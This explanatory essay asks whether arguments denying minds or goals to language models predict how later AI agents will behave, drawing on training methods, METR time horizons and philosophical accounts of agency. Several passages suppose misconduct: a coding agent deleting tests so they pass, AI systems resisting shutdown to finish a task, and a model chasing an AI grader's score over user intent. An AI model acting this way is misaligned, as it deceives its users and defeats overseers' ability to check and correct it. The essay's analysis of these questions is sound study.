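# Whether denying minds or goals to today's language models tells us about future AI systems

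## What is being denied, and of which systems

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and so do the software agents that write code and carry out research tasks with little supervision. Many philosophers and AI researchers hold that these programs have no minds. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) call this position deflationism, the view that attributions of mental states or capacities to language models are mistaken. The rival view, inflationism, is that at least some of these attributions are accurate.

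Deflationism about language models, the claim that they have no minds or goals, does not by itself show that AI systems will not pursue ends of their own. The claim combines minds and goals, and someone may deny that language models have one without denying that they have the other. It also describes language models as they were at a certain date, while the forecast covers AI systems in general, including those nobody has built yet. If the inference were sound, much of the concern about AI systems acting against their users' wishes would rest on a confusion about what such systems are.

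### Three denials

Grzankowski and colleagues note that most authors argue about one capacity or one class of mental states. For example, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that language models lack semantic understanding, and Anders Søgaard defended the opposite view in 2023. Neither thesis settles whether a model can feel pain. Even Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who defend inflationism broadly, leave open whether models are conscious.

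An author may deny that a system has consciousness, beliefs or understanding, or goals, and the difference matters for the forecast. Consciousness is subjective experience, such as feeling pain, joy or confusion. A system has beliefs or understanding if its internal states represent the world, or if it grasps what its words mean. It has a goal, in the sense relevant here, if a particular outcome explains its behaviour, so that it would try another route to that outcome if something blocked the first.

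Only the denial of goals bears directly on whether a system will pursue an outcome against its users' wishes. A chess program selects moves that lead towards checkmate, and when its opponent closes one line of attack it switches to another. It can win even though hardly anyone supposes that it experiences anything or understands what a king is. Psychologists already separate goals from consciousness. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) points out that social psychologists speak of unconscious motivations, and that comparative psychologists explain the behaviour of insects, and even of bacteria, without assuming that these organisms are conscious. Consciousness is a poor guide to what a system will do, though it may matter a great deal for what people owe to the system.

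Belief and understanding matter indirectly, because a system that steers towards an outcome needs some information about its situation and will steer badly if that information is wrong. If language models understood nothing in any sense, that would be a reason to expect them to fail at many tasks. But that reason concerns competence, and the chess program is highly competent in a narrow domain without any grasp of meaning.

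The three denials may not be fully separate. John Searle, whom Shevlin cites, held that genuine mental content requires consciousness, which implies that a system without experience has no genuine goals either. Even if that is the right account of the word "goal", the chess program would still make the same moves, so a forecast of its behavior would not change.

The same point applies to the word "desire". Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish metaphysically demanding states, such as phenomenal consciousness, from undemanding ones, such as belief and desire. On the account they borrow from Jerry Fodor, to desire something is to have an internal state that represents it and plays the causal role that everyday psychology gives to desires. Shevlin draws a similar line between "deep" concepts, which depend on how a system works inside, and "shallow" ones such as belief and desire, which depend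 on this much less. So "this model has no goals" may be true in a demanding sense and false in an undemanding one. Only a denial in the undemanding sense makes a prediction about the model's behaviour, and so gives any reassurance about it.

### How developers make and run a current system

The other half of the question is which systems are being denied minds or goals. The term "language model" covers the products of several different procedures, and following one task through them helps show how they differ. The task here is to repair a program that crashes whenever its input is empty.

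Developers begin with pretraining. They feed the model a very large body of existing text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the sum over all positions of −log p(next token | preceding tokens). A lower sum means that the model gave more probability to the tokens that did come next. Pretraining therefore rewards agreement with the text, so if the text contains a programmer's complaint about a crash followed by a repair, pretraining favours that repair, whether it is good or bad.

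A pretrained model continues documents and is awkward to use as an assistant, so developers train it further on human preferences, commonly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning (RL) makes outputs more or less likely according to a reward for their results. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the "reward model", to predict which answer people will prefer. Its predictions serve as the reward. Because the reward depends on predicted human preferences, Grzankowski and colleagues think it particularly plausible that language models learn to represent human mental states during such training. In the running example, the reward goes to the reply that raters would tend to like, perhaps a clear and courteous explanation, which may not be the reply whose repair works.

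RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the estimate with an automatic check. The model produces many attempts at the repair, a computer runs the unit tests on each, and training makes the kind of attempt that passes more likely. In mathematics, the check can compare the model's answer with a known one. The reward doesn't depend on whether a human would have written the solution that way, unless developers add a term for it. The method is limited to tasks for which such checks are available. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

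Where no such check exists, developers can have another AI model do the grading, and training then rewards whatever that model scores highly. In November 2026, the commentator Zvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that his impression was that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. He did not trace this to any stage of training.

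In long-horizon RL, the reward depends on a long sequence of actions. A model fixing a bug, for example, opens files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again, perhaps hundreds of times, and each action affects what it sees next. The reward may come only at the end, when the repaired program passes its tests. A step that gets no reward by itself, such as writing a script to reproduce the crash, becomes more likely if it tends to occur in sequences that succeed.

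All of these stages change the model's weights. The software around the model neither changes the weights nor rewards anything, but without it the model could only produce text. A language agent is a language model that such software runs in a loop. The software passes the task to the model, executes the commands the model writes, returns the results, and often stores notes that it later adds to the model's input. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calls this software a scaffold. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold for each model before testing it.

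### Why the date of a denial matters

A deflationary verdict is a specific denial about a specific kind of system, made for a stated reason. Its ground is the fact about the system on which it rests. A verdict is tied to a particular time because its ground is. The best-known verdict of 2021 comes from Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as saying that text from a language model "is not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world". Its ground was that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". The most prominent language model then was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020 after pretraining alone. The ground fairly described how GPT-3 was trained, whether or not it supports the verdict.

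In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's conversational model LaMDA was conscious. As Shevlin recounts, few if any experts agreed. Their denial was about consciousness, so it could be entirely right and still leave open what LaMDA, or a successor, would do with a set of tools and a long task.

Shevlin collects several verdicts from 2023 that rest on similar grounds. Demszky and colleagues wrote that language models "simply predict the next phrase or sentence". Birhane and colleagues described them as sequence predictors that lack the embodied and relational functioning required for scientific meaning-making. The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge called a language model "just a statistical algorithm" that does not think or consider. By then ChatGPT was in wide use, and its developers had trained it for conversation after pretraining, so describing it as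 a text predictor already left out a stage of its training.

A frontier system of 2026 may have gone through all the stages above and may run inside a scaffold with tools and notes. In late 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, which gives some evidence of how much the later stages contributed. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (everything after pretraining) and the shift to reasoning models. But the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, OpenAI concedes that it used little held-out text, and a change in how the models split text into tokens may distort the comparison. Pretraining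 has also improved again since GPT-5.3. Still, if Zvi's reading is even roughly right, "it was trained to predict text" describes the part of these systems that changed least in the years after the verdicts of 2023.

Sceptics' descriptions have changed too. Shevlin quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as saying of such systems that "they're just looking, basically, at autocomplete". By May 2026, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus was attributing much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and harnesses (also called scaffolds), and he took this as support for his doubts about language models themselves. He may be right, but people deploy models together with these tools, so a forecast about the combined systems can't rest on a verdict on the model alone. Inflationist arguments are limited in the same way. Grzankowski and colleagues confine their main argument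 to chat assistants because the variety of actual and possible AI systems would complicate it.

### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon gives a rough idea of how far the systems themselves have changed. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each model the same tasks, usually six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

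p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b·log t)))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are numbers fitted for each model. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which happens when log t = a/b. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

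GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of 3.5 minutes on the suite that METR (2026) released in January. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

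That warning should be taken literally, since Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the value for Opus 4.6. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and noted that results become more sensitive to such modelling choices as models exhaust the task suite. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though it would barely change the doubling rate. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from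 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 was near the bottom of that 2-to-30-minute range, so some of the later gains were easier than the multiples suggest. Still, an error of a factor of 2.3 is too small to reduce a sixteen-hour horizon to minutes.

There is more dispute about how far the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's newest evaluation of public models. According to Newsroom America's summary, it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially while judgement lags behind coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from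 "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmark suggests.

These results measure capability, and success on longer tasks does not by itself show that a model has goals. In a METR test the evaluators choose the task, so a high score shows that the model can do what they asked. It does not show how the model would act if they withdrew the request, or whether it did the task to bring about some further outcome. Nor does a low score show that a model lacks goals. GPT-4's 3.5 minutes showed only that it could not have got far with any goals it had. METR also keeps the two questions separate. After testing Claude Opus 5.5 on difficult long tasks in September, METR (2026) stated that its summary did not attempt to assess whether the model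 has particular alignment properties, meaning whether its conduct fits what its developers and users intend.

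## Which reasons for the denial also apply to later systems

Success on METR's tasks does not settle whether a model has goals, so anyone who denies goals to later systems needs some other reason. Most of the available reasons concern earlier systems. A denial about one system extends to another only if the reason for it is also true of the new system and still supports the denial there.

Someone might say that GPT-3 had no goals because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. This reason doesn't apply to a coding agent whose developers have also rewarded it for repairing programs, so we can't use it to conclude that the agent has no goals. Someone might also say that GPT-3 had no goals because it was not alive. This reason also applies to the coding agent. But a chess program is not alive and still steers towards checkmate, so not being alive is a poor reason to expect that a system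 will not steer towards an outcome.

If a reason for denying that language models have goals doesn't apply to a later system, the denial may still be true of that system. Similarly, a bakery that was closed because it was Sunday may be closed on Monday because the baker is ill. Suppose someone argues that language models had no goals because their developers trained them only on prediction, and that a new agent therefore has goals because it has had other training. Logicians call this mistake denying the antecedent. Even if a system that has only learned to predict text has no goals, that doesn't tell us whether a system that has learned more has any. Someone who thinks the new agent has no goals needs a new argument, and so does someone who thinks it has them. One argument for goals is the philosopher Patrick Butlin's case that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions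 for a minimal kind of agency.

### Failures to generalise

Grzankowski and colleagues sort the arguments for deflationism into two strategies. One of them, the robustness strategy, rests on a model's mistakes. They introduce it with a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everyone else's, which leads the tutor to suspect cheating or memorised answers. Applied to language models, the argument is that a model with a certain capacity should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails at one of these tasks, the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes elsewhere, and we should be less confident that the model has it. Tomer Ullman made this kind of argument in 2023 about theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want, after finding that small changes to standard test stories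 made the models answer wrongly.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be informative, but they doubt that many of them show that a capacity is missing. A model may have the capacity and fail for an unrelated reason. For example, language models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens and have no direct access to its letters, which is closer to a limit of perception than of reasoning. People make systematic errors as well. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's. Some language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle whose answer is that the surgeon is the injured boy's mother. They kept giving that answer after the questioner had changed the story so that it no longer fit.

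Their other two replies concern what counts as a fair test. A researcher who suspects memorisation has to write new questions, but it is unclear how new they must be. Changing the names in a familiar story may not be enough, but people also do better on reasoning problems that resemble ones they have met. It is also unclear which human features are part of a capacity. For example, people usually feel some discomfort when evidence contradicts a belief. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without it has no beliefs. If it only accompanies belief in humans, a system without it may still have beliefs.

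The main weakness of the robustness strategy for forecasting is that its evidence quickly goes out of date. It relies on particular models having failed particular tests, and nobody can assume that a later model will fail them. Grzankowski and colleagues themselves attribute the mistake about Moses to early or smaller models. Nor can anyone assume that later models will fail at long tasks. In *Transforming Agency*, an analysis of whether language models are agents, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) report that these models scored far behind humans on tests of agent work, and they explain how errors build up when nobody is there to correct them. A system that is 98% accurate at designing and following a cake recipe may still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step had a 98% chance of being right and no errors were corrected, a 50-step task would succeed only about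 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). But Barandiaran and Almendros called it an open empirical question whether such systems could at least operate as if they were agents, and the growth of METR's horizons from minutes to many hours is evidence that the gap has narrowed.

This deflationary strategy applies more directly to goals than the others do, because a goal in the undemanding sense should itself generalise. Suppose that a coding agent usually repairs a crash by editing one particular file, and the evaluators lock that file. If the agent repeats the same edit until its time runs out, that is evidence that it had learned a routine. If it finds another way to stop the crash, that is some evidence that the outcome was guiding its behaviour, although it may have met locked files in training. Either result would be informative, but the evaluators have to test the new agent to get it. A failure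 would also need careful interpretation, because an agent can pursue an outcome but lack the skill to reach it.

### Explanations from training and mechanism

The other strategy that Grzankowski and colleagues discuss is etiological. Its proponents grant that a model behaves as if it had some mental state, but argue that, given what causes this behaviour, we can't conclude that the state is there. The causes may lie in the model's training or in the mechanism that produces each output. A superfluity argument of this kind holds that the causes explain the behaviour so fully that the mental state adds nothing to the explanation. An exclusion argument holds that a system whose behaviour has such causes cannot have the mental state.

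In a training-based example of superfluity, a model writes that it is sad. Its training on human text full of similar statements explains why, so there is no need to suppose that it feels anything. In a mechanistic example, a model appears to assert that Paris is the capital of France, but it is only predicting the next token, so there is no need to credit it with a belief about Paris.

According to Grzankowski and colleagues, an argument of this kind works only if the non-mental explanation competes with the mental one and is the better of the two. Often the two do not compete. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass without refuting the explanation that the person was thirsty, and anyone who claims that "it is just matrix multiplication" does rule out a mental explanation has to justify treating that case differently. "It was trained to predict text" has the same problem,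 because predicting varied text includes a great many tasks. For example, completing "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is ..." is a logic task as well as a prediction task.

The non-mental explanation is usually called better because it is simpler, in that it assumes fewer entities. But simplicity decides between two explanations only when they are otherwise equally good, and Grzankowski and colleagues object that "matrix multiplication" would explain any output and so predicts none in particular. The claim that a model has a theory of mind predicts that the model will succeed at other tasks that need one. They concede that the argument about reports of experience is plausible, because training on human reports may fully explain why a model produces them. This concession is about consciousness and doesn't help predict what a model will do.

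Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, question the inference that a system trained on a simple objective must itself be simple. By the same reasoning, they suggest, humans would be "just next-child producers", since natural selection favoured whatever left more descendants. They also note that the claim that language models are trained only to predict the next token is now often wrong, although in 2025 most of the data and computing power still went into pretraining. Even so, a denial based on that claim fails once developers add any other kind of training.

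Some reasons for the denial are based on what a model's training included, such as human reports of feelings. These remain true when developers add further training stages. For example, a model rewarded for repairing programs has usually been pretrained on human text first. Reasons based on what the training left out can become false, sometimes within months, if developers add what was missing.

Mechanistic reasons are much more durable, because a model's outputs come from matrix multiplication however long developers train it. But a neural network that plays chess also works by matrix multiplication, and it selects moves that lead to checkmate. Systems that steer towards outcomes and systems that do not can both work this way, so the mechanism is no reason to deny that a particular system steers towards outcomes. The objection that a language model is "just a machine" is no stronger. Hussain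 and colleagues allow that someone may define cognition as a human capacity and validly conclude that no machine has it, but a conclusion that follows from a definition gives no information about how the machine will behave.

Exclusion arguments also come in mechanistic and training-based versions. Grzankowski and colleagues give a mechanistic example about pain. Some language models playing a game avoid options that the rules describe as painful. The objection to treating this as evidence of pain is that only a system with a body can feel pain, and matrix multiplication is a disembodied process. The training-based example is Bender and her co-authors' argument that language models do not understand what they write. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that supporters of any exclusion argument must show both that the system lacks some condition and that the mental state requires that condition.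 Cognitive scientists still dispute, for instance, whether consciousness requires a body.

### Whether training on live interaction supplies a listener

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) starts from an account of human conversation. People who talk to each other share common ground and know that they share it, intend to convey something, and keep track of each other's states of mind. Readers use the same abilities on any text and form a partial picture of whoever wrote it, so a fluent text seems to have a mind behind it whether or not it does. The paper denies that language models have communicative intent or any model of the reader's state of mind. Its reasons are that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and that the machine does not have the ability to do so.

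The claim about training data concerns what the training left out, so developers could make it false by adding what was missing. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) gives a fuller list of what written text lacks. It points out that a text does not directly show why its author chose certain words, or which words the author considered and rejected. If someone asks where Taylor lives and hears "somewhere in the U.S.", the vagueness suggests that the speaker doesn't know or would rather not say, because a more specific answer was available. Text also lacks the immediate reaction of a confused listener, so a model learns from every text as if all were equally easy to understand.

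Later training supplies some of these things. In RLHF, people compare two answers, so the training signal includes an alternative and a reader's reaction to it. It usually doesn't include the reason for the preference, and the rater may be judging on behalf of an imagined user. Training on real conversations would come closer, because users who have been misunderstood tend to say so. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) goes further and uses communicative success as the learning signal. But RL with verifiable rewards adds no listener. When a coding agent runs unit tests, they pass or fail without anyone understanding or misunderstanding the agent. So this part of the argument may still describe most of an agent's later training, even if the agent has had an enormous amount of reinforcement learning.

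Bender sets a stricter standard in lecture slides on the "octopus test", a thought experiment that she and Alexander Koller published in 2020. An octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands, learns the patterns in their messages, and then starts to answer one of them in the other's place. It cannot help when that person describes an emergency, because it has only seen the form of the messages. Bender concludes that learning meaning requires access to the outside world, so that a learner can form and test hypotheses about what people intend. A coding agent meets part of this standard if it guesses what a user wanted, changes the program accordingly, and receives a correction. Its outside world consists of files and programs, and it is debatable how far access to these meets Bender's requirement.

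The claim that training never included "sharing thoughts with a listener" can also be read in two ways. It may mean that nobody responded to the model's own text during training, which is false of models trained with RLHF. Or it may mean that the model never had a thought to share, and no amount of interaction would make that false. But this second reading assumes that the model has no thoughts, so it can't be independent evidence that the model's text has no meaning behind it.

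If the claim about training failed, the claim about ability would need its own support. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* offers little beyond the argument that training data are only form. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) says that the 2021 paper only gestures at the philosophical basis of its view, and credits later authors, including Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), with making the case in detail. In other slides, Bender (2024) argues that an agent that can recognise only the communicative intents programmed into it cannot take a full part in joint activities. That may be true, but a model that learns from varied conversations is not obviously limited to a fixed list of intents.

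In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues suggest a different criterion for telling real communicative intent from mere control over a model's output. They ask whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. No training stage affects this accountability. A company could accept legal responsibility for its chatbot's statements without changing the model's weights or the text it produces.

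There is now some direct evidence on whether models represent what other people intend. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested six models from four families with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's internal activations. The probes recovered what the sender of a message was trying to accomplish, even when the model had to infer it from context. The paper reports that this representation is already present after pretraining. This is evidence against the denial that a language model has any model of the reader's state of mind, because in a conversation the sender of the message also reads the reply. Since the finding holds for pretraining alone, the inference behind the denial was in some doubt even where its premise was true.

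The models often failed to act on this information. When a sender wanted recognition, the models tended to offer unrequested feedback, and their replies respected the sender's intent only about 65% of the time. A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Representing someone else's intent is also different from having an intent of one's own, so the probes do not change the rest of the 2021 verdict.

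Communicative intent, the aim of getting a listener to understand something, is only one kind of goal, however. An agent that repairs a program may have no such aim and still try one approach after another until the tests pass. So even if the 2021 denial of communicative intent holds for every later system, it does not rule out this kind of persistence, which is the behaviour that matters for risk.

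Some people who have used the phrase "stochastic parrot" limit its scope. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, explains that she and her co-authors meant the phrase to name the error of inferring intelligence from fluent language. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that she also distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which she does not consider stochastic parrots. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* steps back from the phrase for agentic systems in particular, although its writer had used it before.

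Bender has not withdrawn the argument. In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots*, she quotes its central sentences again and tries to correct misconceptions about them. But her other recent work gives a reason not to apply the argument to everything called AI. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, though people use it as if it did. If she is right, the fact that two systems are both called AI is no evidence that they share the features that supported a conclusion about one of them.

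### Computation, life and autonomous agency

Other reasons for the denial are about what AI systems are, so they apply however a system is trained. The oldest is John Searle's. In 1980 he described a person who answers questions in Chinese by matching symbols according to a rulebook, without understanding any of it. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Barandiaran and Almendros question how far intuitions about this case can be trusted at the scale of a modern model. They estimate that a person doing GPT-3's arithmetic by hand, at ten seconds per operation and forty hours a week, would need about 500 million years to summarise one essay.

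If Searle was right, his reason for denying that programs understand applies to every later system that runs as a program on a computer, whatever rewards its developers used. But his thought experiment is about whether the person following the rulebook understands Chinese, and it assumes that the person's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the rulebook were for chess, the person could win games without knowing they were playing a game. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that a program will not pursue an outcome.

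Searle's argument would yield a forecast if it were combined with the premise that only a system with genuine understanding can reason well over long stretches. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* mentions that some people think the question of genuine content matters for predicting what current architectures will be able to do. If Searle's argument were combined with that premise, every success at a long task that needs flexible reasoning would count against the two taken together.

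The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that we should take seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on being alive. He stresses that living organisms continually regulate and maintain their own bodies, which a computer running a program does not do. Grzankowski and colleagues, who think that having a circulatory system is irrelevant to having a mind, cite him as someone who disagrees. No present AI system is alive, and longer training will not change that. But this is a reason to deny only that AI systems are conscious. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence and does not argue that a lifeless system would be unable to plan or get things done.

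Barandiaran and Almendros come much closer to denying goals. They hold that an autonomous agent must meet three conditions, which they illustrate with a bacterium swimming towards sugar. The first is individuality, which the bacterium has because it produces and maintains itself. The second is normativity. Because the bacterium has to maintain itself, some things are good for it and others bad, so its norms come from its own organisation. The third is interactional asymmetry. The bacterium is the source of its behaviour, since it adjusts its own exchange with its surroundings. They extend the account from metabolism to habits, so that a philosopher struggling to write a good paper is following norms that come from an identity she has built up through her actions.

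On this account, a language model is not an autonomous agent, because people build and maintain it, the loss function or reward that shapes it is external, and it has nothing at stake if it fails. When running, it responds to prompts, and Barandiaran and Almendros add that a bare model keeps no internal memory of what it has processed. As evidence that a model lacks norms, they say it never notices its mistakes unless someone asks it to check. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own remark that developers now often build self-evaluation into reasoning models, but their main argument doesn't depend on the claim.

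Most of Barandiaran and Almendros's argument would still hold after long-horizon RL. Developers set the reward for a successful repair, just as they set the pretraining loss, and a longer task does not make a system produce its own parts. Only the condition about the source of behaviour comes noticeably closer to being met. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that software which gives a model tools, notes and a loop can partly free it from merely reacting, because the model's output then shapes its later input. They still conclude that such a system is not a genuine agent, because it does not meet the other two conditions.

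They deny that a model generates its own purposes. They describe language models as automata that people can direct with goals stated in ordinary language, and that can partly check whether the results match the goal. Their table of terms reserves "purpose" for humans but lists "goal" among the words that apply to both humans and machines. A goal that comes from outside is enough for the risk described at the start of this report. If training taught a coding agent to make tests pass by any available means, including deleting them, its goal would have come from outside and would still conflict with what the user wanted.

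The account does bear on the risk that AI systems will resist being switched off. A bacterium moves away from poison because its own existence depends on doing so. If AI systems have no such stake in their own survival, they will not resist being switched off for the reason that animals resist death. They might still resist because being switched off would leave a task unfinished. Whether training produces such behaviour is an empirical question that the definition of agency cannot settle.

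Barandiaran and Almendros are not reassured by their own conclusion. They note that language models would easily count as agents under a computational theory of mind. They also warn that deflationists neglect what the systems can actually do when they attribute most of the risks to other people's inflated views of AI, as if the danger would fade once those views were corrected.

### The grounds compared

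The table covers each change separately. "Memory" means that software stores notes and returns them to the model without training it further. "Autonomy" means that the system acts for long periods with little supervision.

| Ground | Long-horizon RL | Memory | Autonomy | What the ground would support denying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fails varied tests | Needs new tests | Needs new tests | Needs new tests, because errors can build up | The capacity tested, which may be the pursuit of a goal |
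| Developers trained it only to predict text | False | No effect | No effect | Whatever needs more than prediction, possibly including goals |
| Its training text contained reports of experience | Still true | Still true | Still true | That its own reports are evidence of consciousness |
| Its training never included a listener | False only if people respond during training | No effect | No effect | Understanding and communicative intent |
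| It works by matrix multiplication | Still true | Still true | Still true | Nothing about goals |
| It only manipulates symbols (Searle) | Still true | Still true | Still true | Understanding and genuine mental content |
| It is not alive (Seth) | Still true | Still true | Still true | Consciousness |
| It does not maintain itself or set its own norms (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Still true | Still true | Still true | Autonomous agency and purposes of its own |
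| It only reacts to prompts (Barandiaran and Almendros) | Little effect by itself | Weaker | Weaker | Autonomous agency, and some unprompted action |

The reasons that hold in every column are mostly about consciousness, understanding or full agency. Those about whether a system pursues outcomes either depend on training that developers have since changed or are test results that need repeating. So a person can be right that no program will ever be conscious, for a reason that holds for all future programs, and still have no reason to predict that these programs will lack goals.

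A reason that applied to later systems and also bore on their behaviour would be an exception to this pattern. For instance, someone might prove that no system of a certain architecture can keep track of an outcome over more than a few steps. None of the arguments above meets both conditions.

### How much confidence is left when a ground fails

Some simple arithmetic shows how far an old verdict can support a forecast. Let p be the chance that the ground persists in the new system. Let a be the chance that the new system has no goals if the ground persists, and b the chance that it has none if the ground does not. The ground either persists or it doesn't, so the two cases together give

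P(no goals in the new system) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

The following values are purely illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose that a = 0.95, so the ground is strong evidence wherever it holds, and that b = 0.5. If the new system closely resembles the old one, p might be 0.9:

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905

If developers have changed the training a great deal, p might be 0.3:

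0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.285 + 0.35 = 0.635

Confidence that the system has no goals falls from about 90% to about 64%, even though the argument about the old system is just as strong. If the ground's failure showed that the system does have goals, b would be 0 and confidence would fall to about 29%. On these numbers, the system still probably has no goals, but few people would find 64% confidence reassuring enough to deploy a powerful agent without supervision.

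The formula also separates the two conditions of the test. The value of p depends on whether the ground is still true, and a depends on whether it still supports the denial. For lifelessness, p is practically 1, so the result is about a. A high result would require arguing that lifeless systems rarely pursue outcomes, and the chess program is already a counterexample. It would be a mistake to set a = 0.95 because lifelessness is strong evidence against consciousness, since a refers to goals.

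If a verdict rests on several grounds, p is the chance that at least one of them persists. With two independent grounds whose chances are 0.3 and 0.5, p is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the result rises to about 0.79 if either ground alone would justify a = 0.95. But grounds that concern training are rarely independent. If developers start to reward a model for its results in live conversations, both "it only predicts text" and "nobody ever responded to it" become false, so the second ground can't support the verdict once the first has failed.

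When p is low, the result depends mostly on b, and the old verdict gives no information about b. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.95, the result ranges from 0.285 to 0.985 as b goes from 0 to 1. With p = 0.9 and the same a, it ranges only from 0.855 to 0.955, so the value assumed for b hardly matters when the new system is nearly the same as the old one.

Setting b = 0.5 is as much a claim about the new system as setting it to 0.2 or 0.9. A forecaster can justify a value only with evidence about that system, such as which outcomes its developers rewarded and what it does when something blocks its usual way of reaching one of them.

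## What reinforcement learning adds to prediction

Knowing which outcomes developers rewarded helps a forecaster only if reward is related to goals. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks it is. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning produces agents and that supervised learning, in which a system learns to match inputs with correct outputs, does not. If he is right, a denial of goals that was true of a pretrained model might be false of a later one because it was trained with reinforcement learning.

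Butlin means a minimal kind of agency, which requires no emotions or reflection on one's motives but does require that the system's activity can go well or badly by some standard that isn't arbitrary. A glacier reshapes a valley, but no such standard applies to it. One does apply to a heart, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood, but a heart isn't an agent either. Agency therefore requires something more, which Butlin looks for in how the system learned. He sets aside accounts of agency that centre on living things, including an earlier one that Barandiaran co-wrote, so his conclusion is compatible with AI systems lacking agency in that fuller sense.

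### Dretske's conditions

Butlin starts from the work of Fred Dretske, a philosopher who held that action is behaviour governed by thought. For Dretske, an output of type B is an action if it meets three conditions:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce outputs of type B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

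A bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at one, likes the taste, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. If the state had not correlated with red pellets, pecking in that state would not have been rewarded, and the bird would not have learned to do it. Dretske concludes that the state represents red pellets, and that this content helps explain why the bird pecks.

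A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and switches on the heating, but its manufacturer set up the connection. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count when design and evolution do not. Butlin replies that without the learning requirement, thermostats and some plants would be agents, and that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew. He admits that a full justification needs more, and grants Dretske the requirement.

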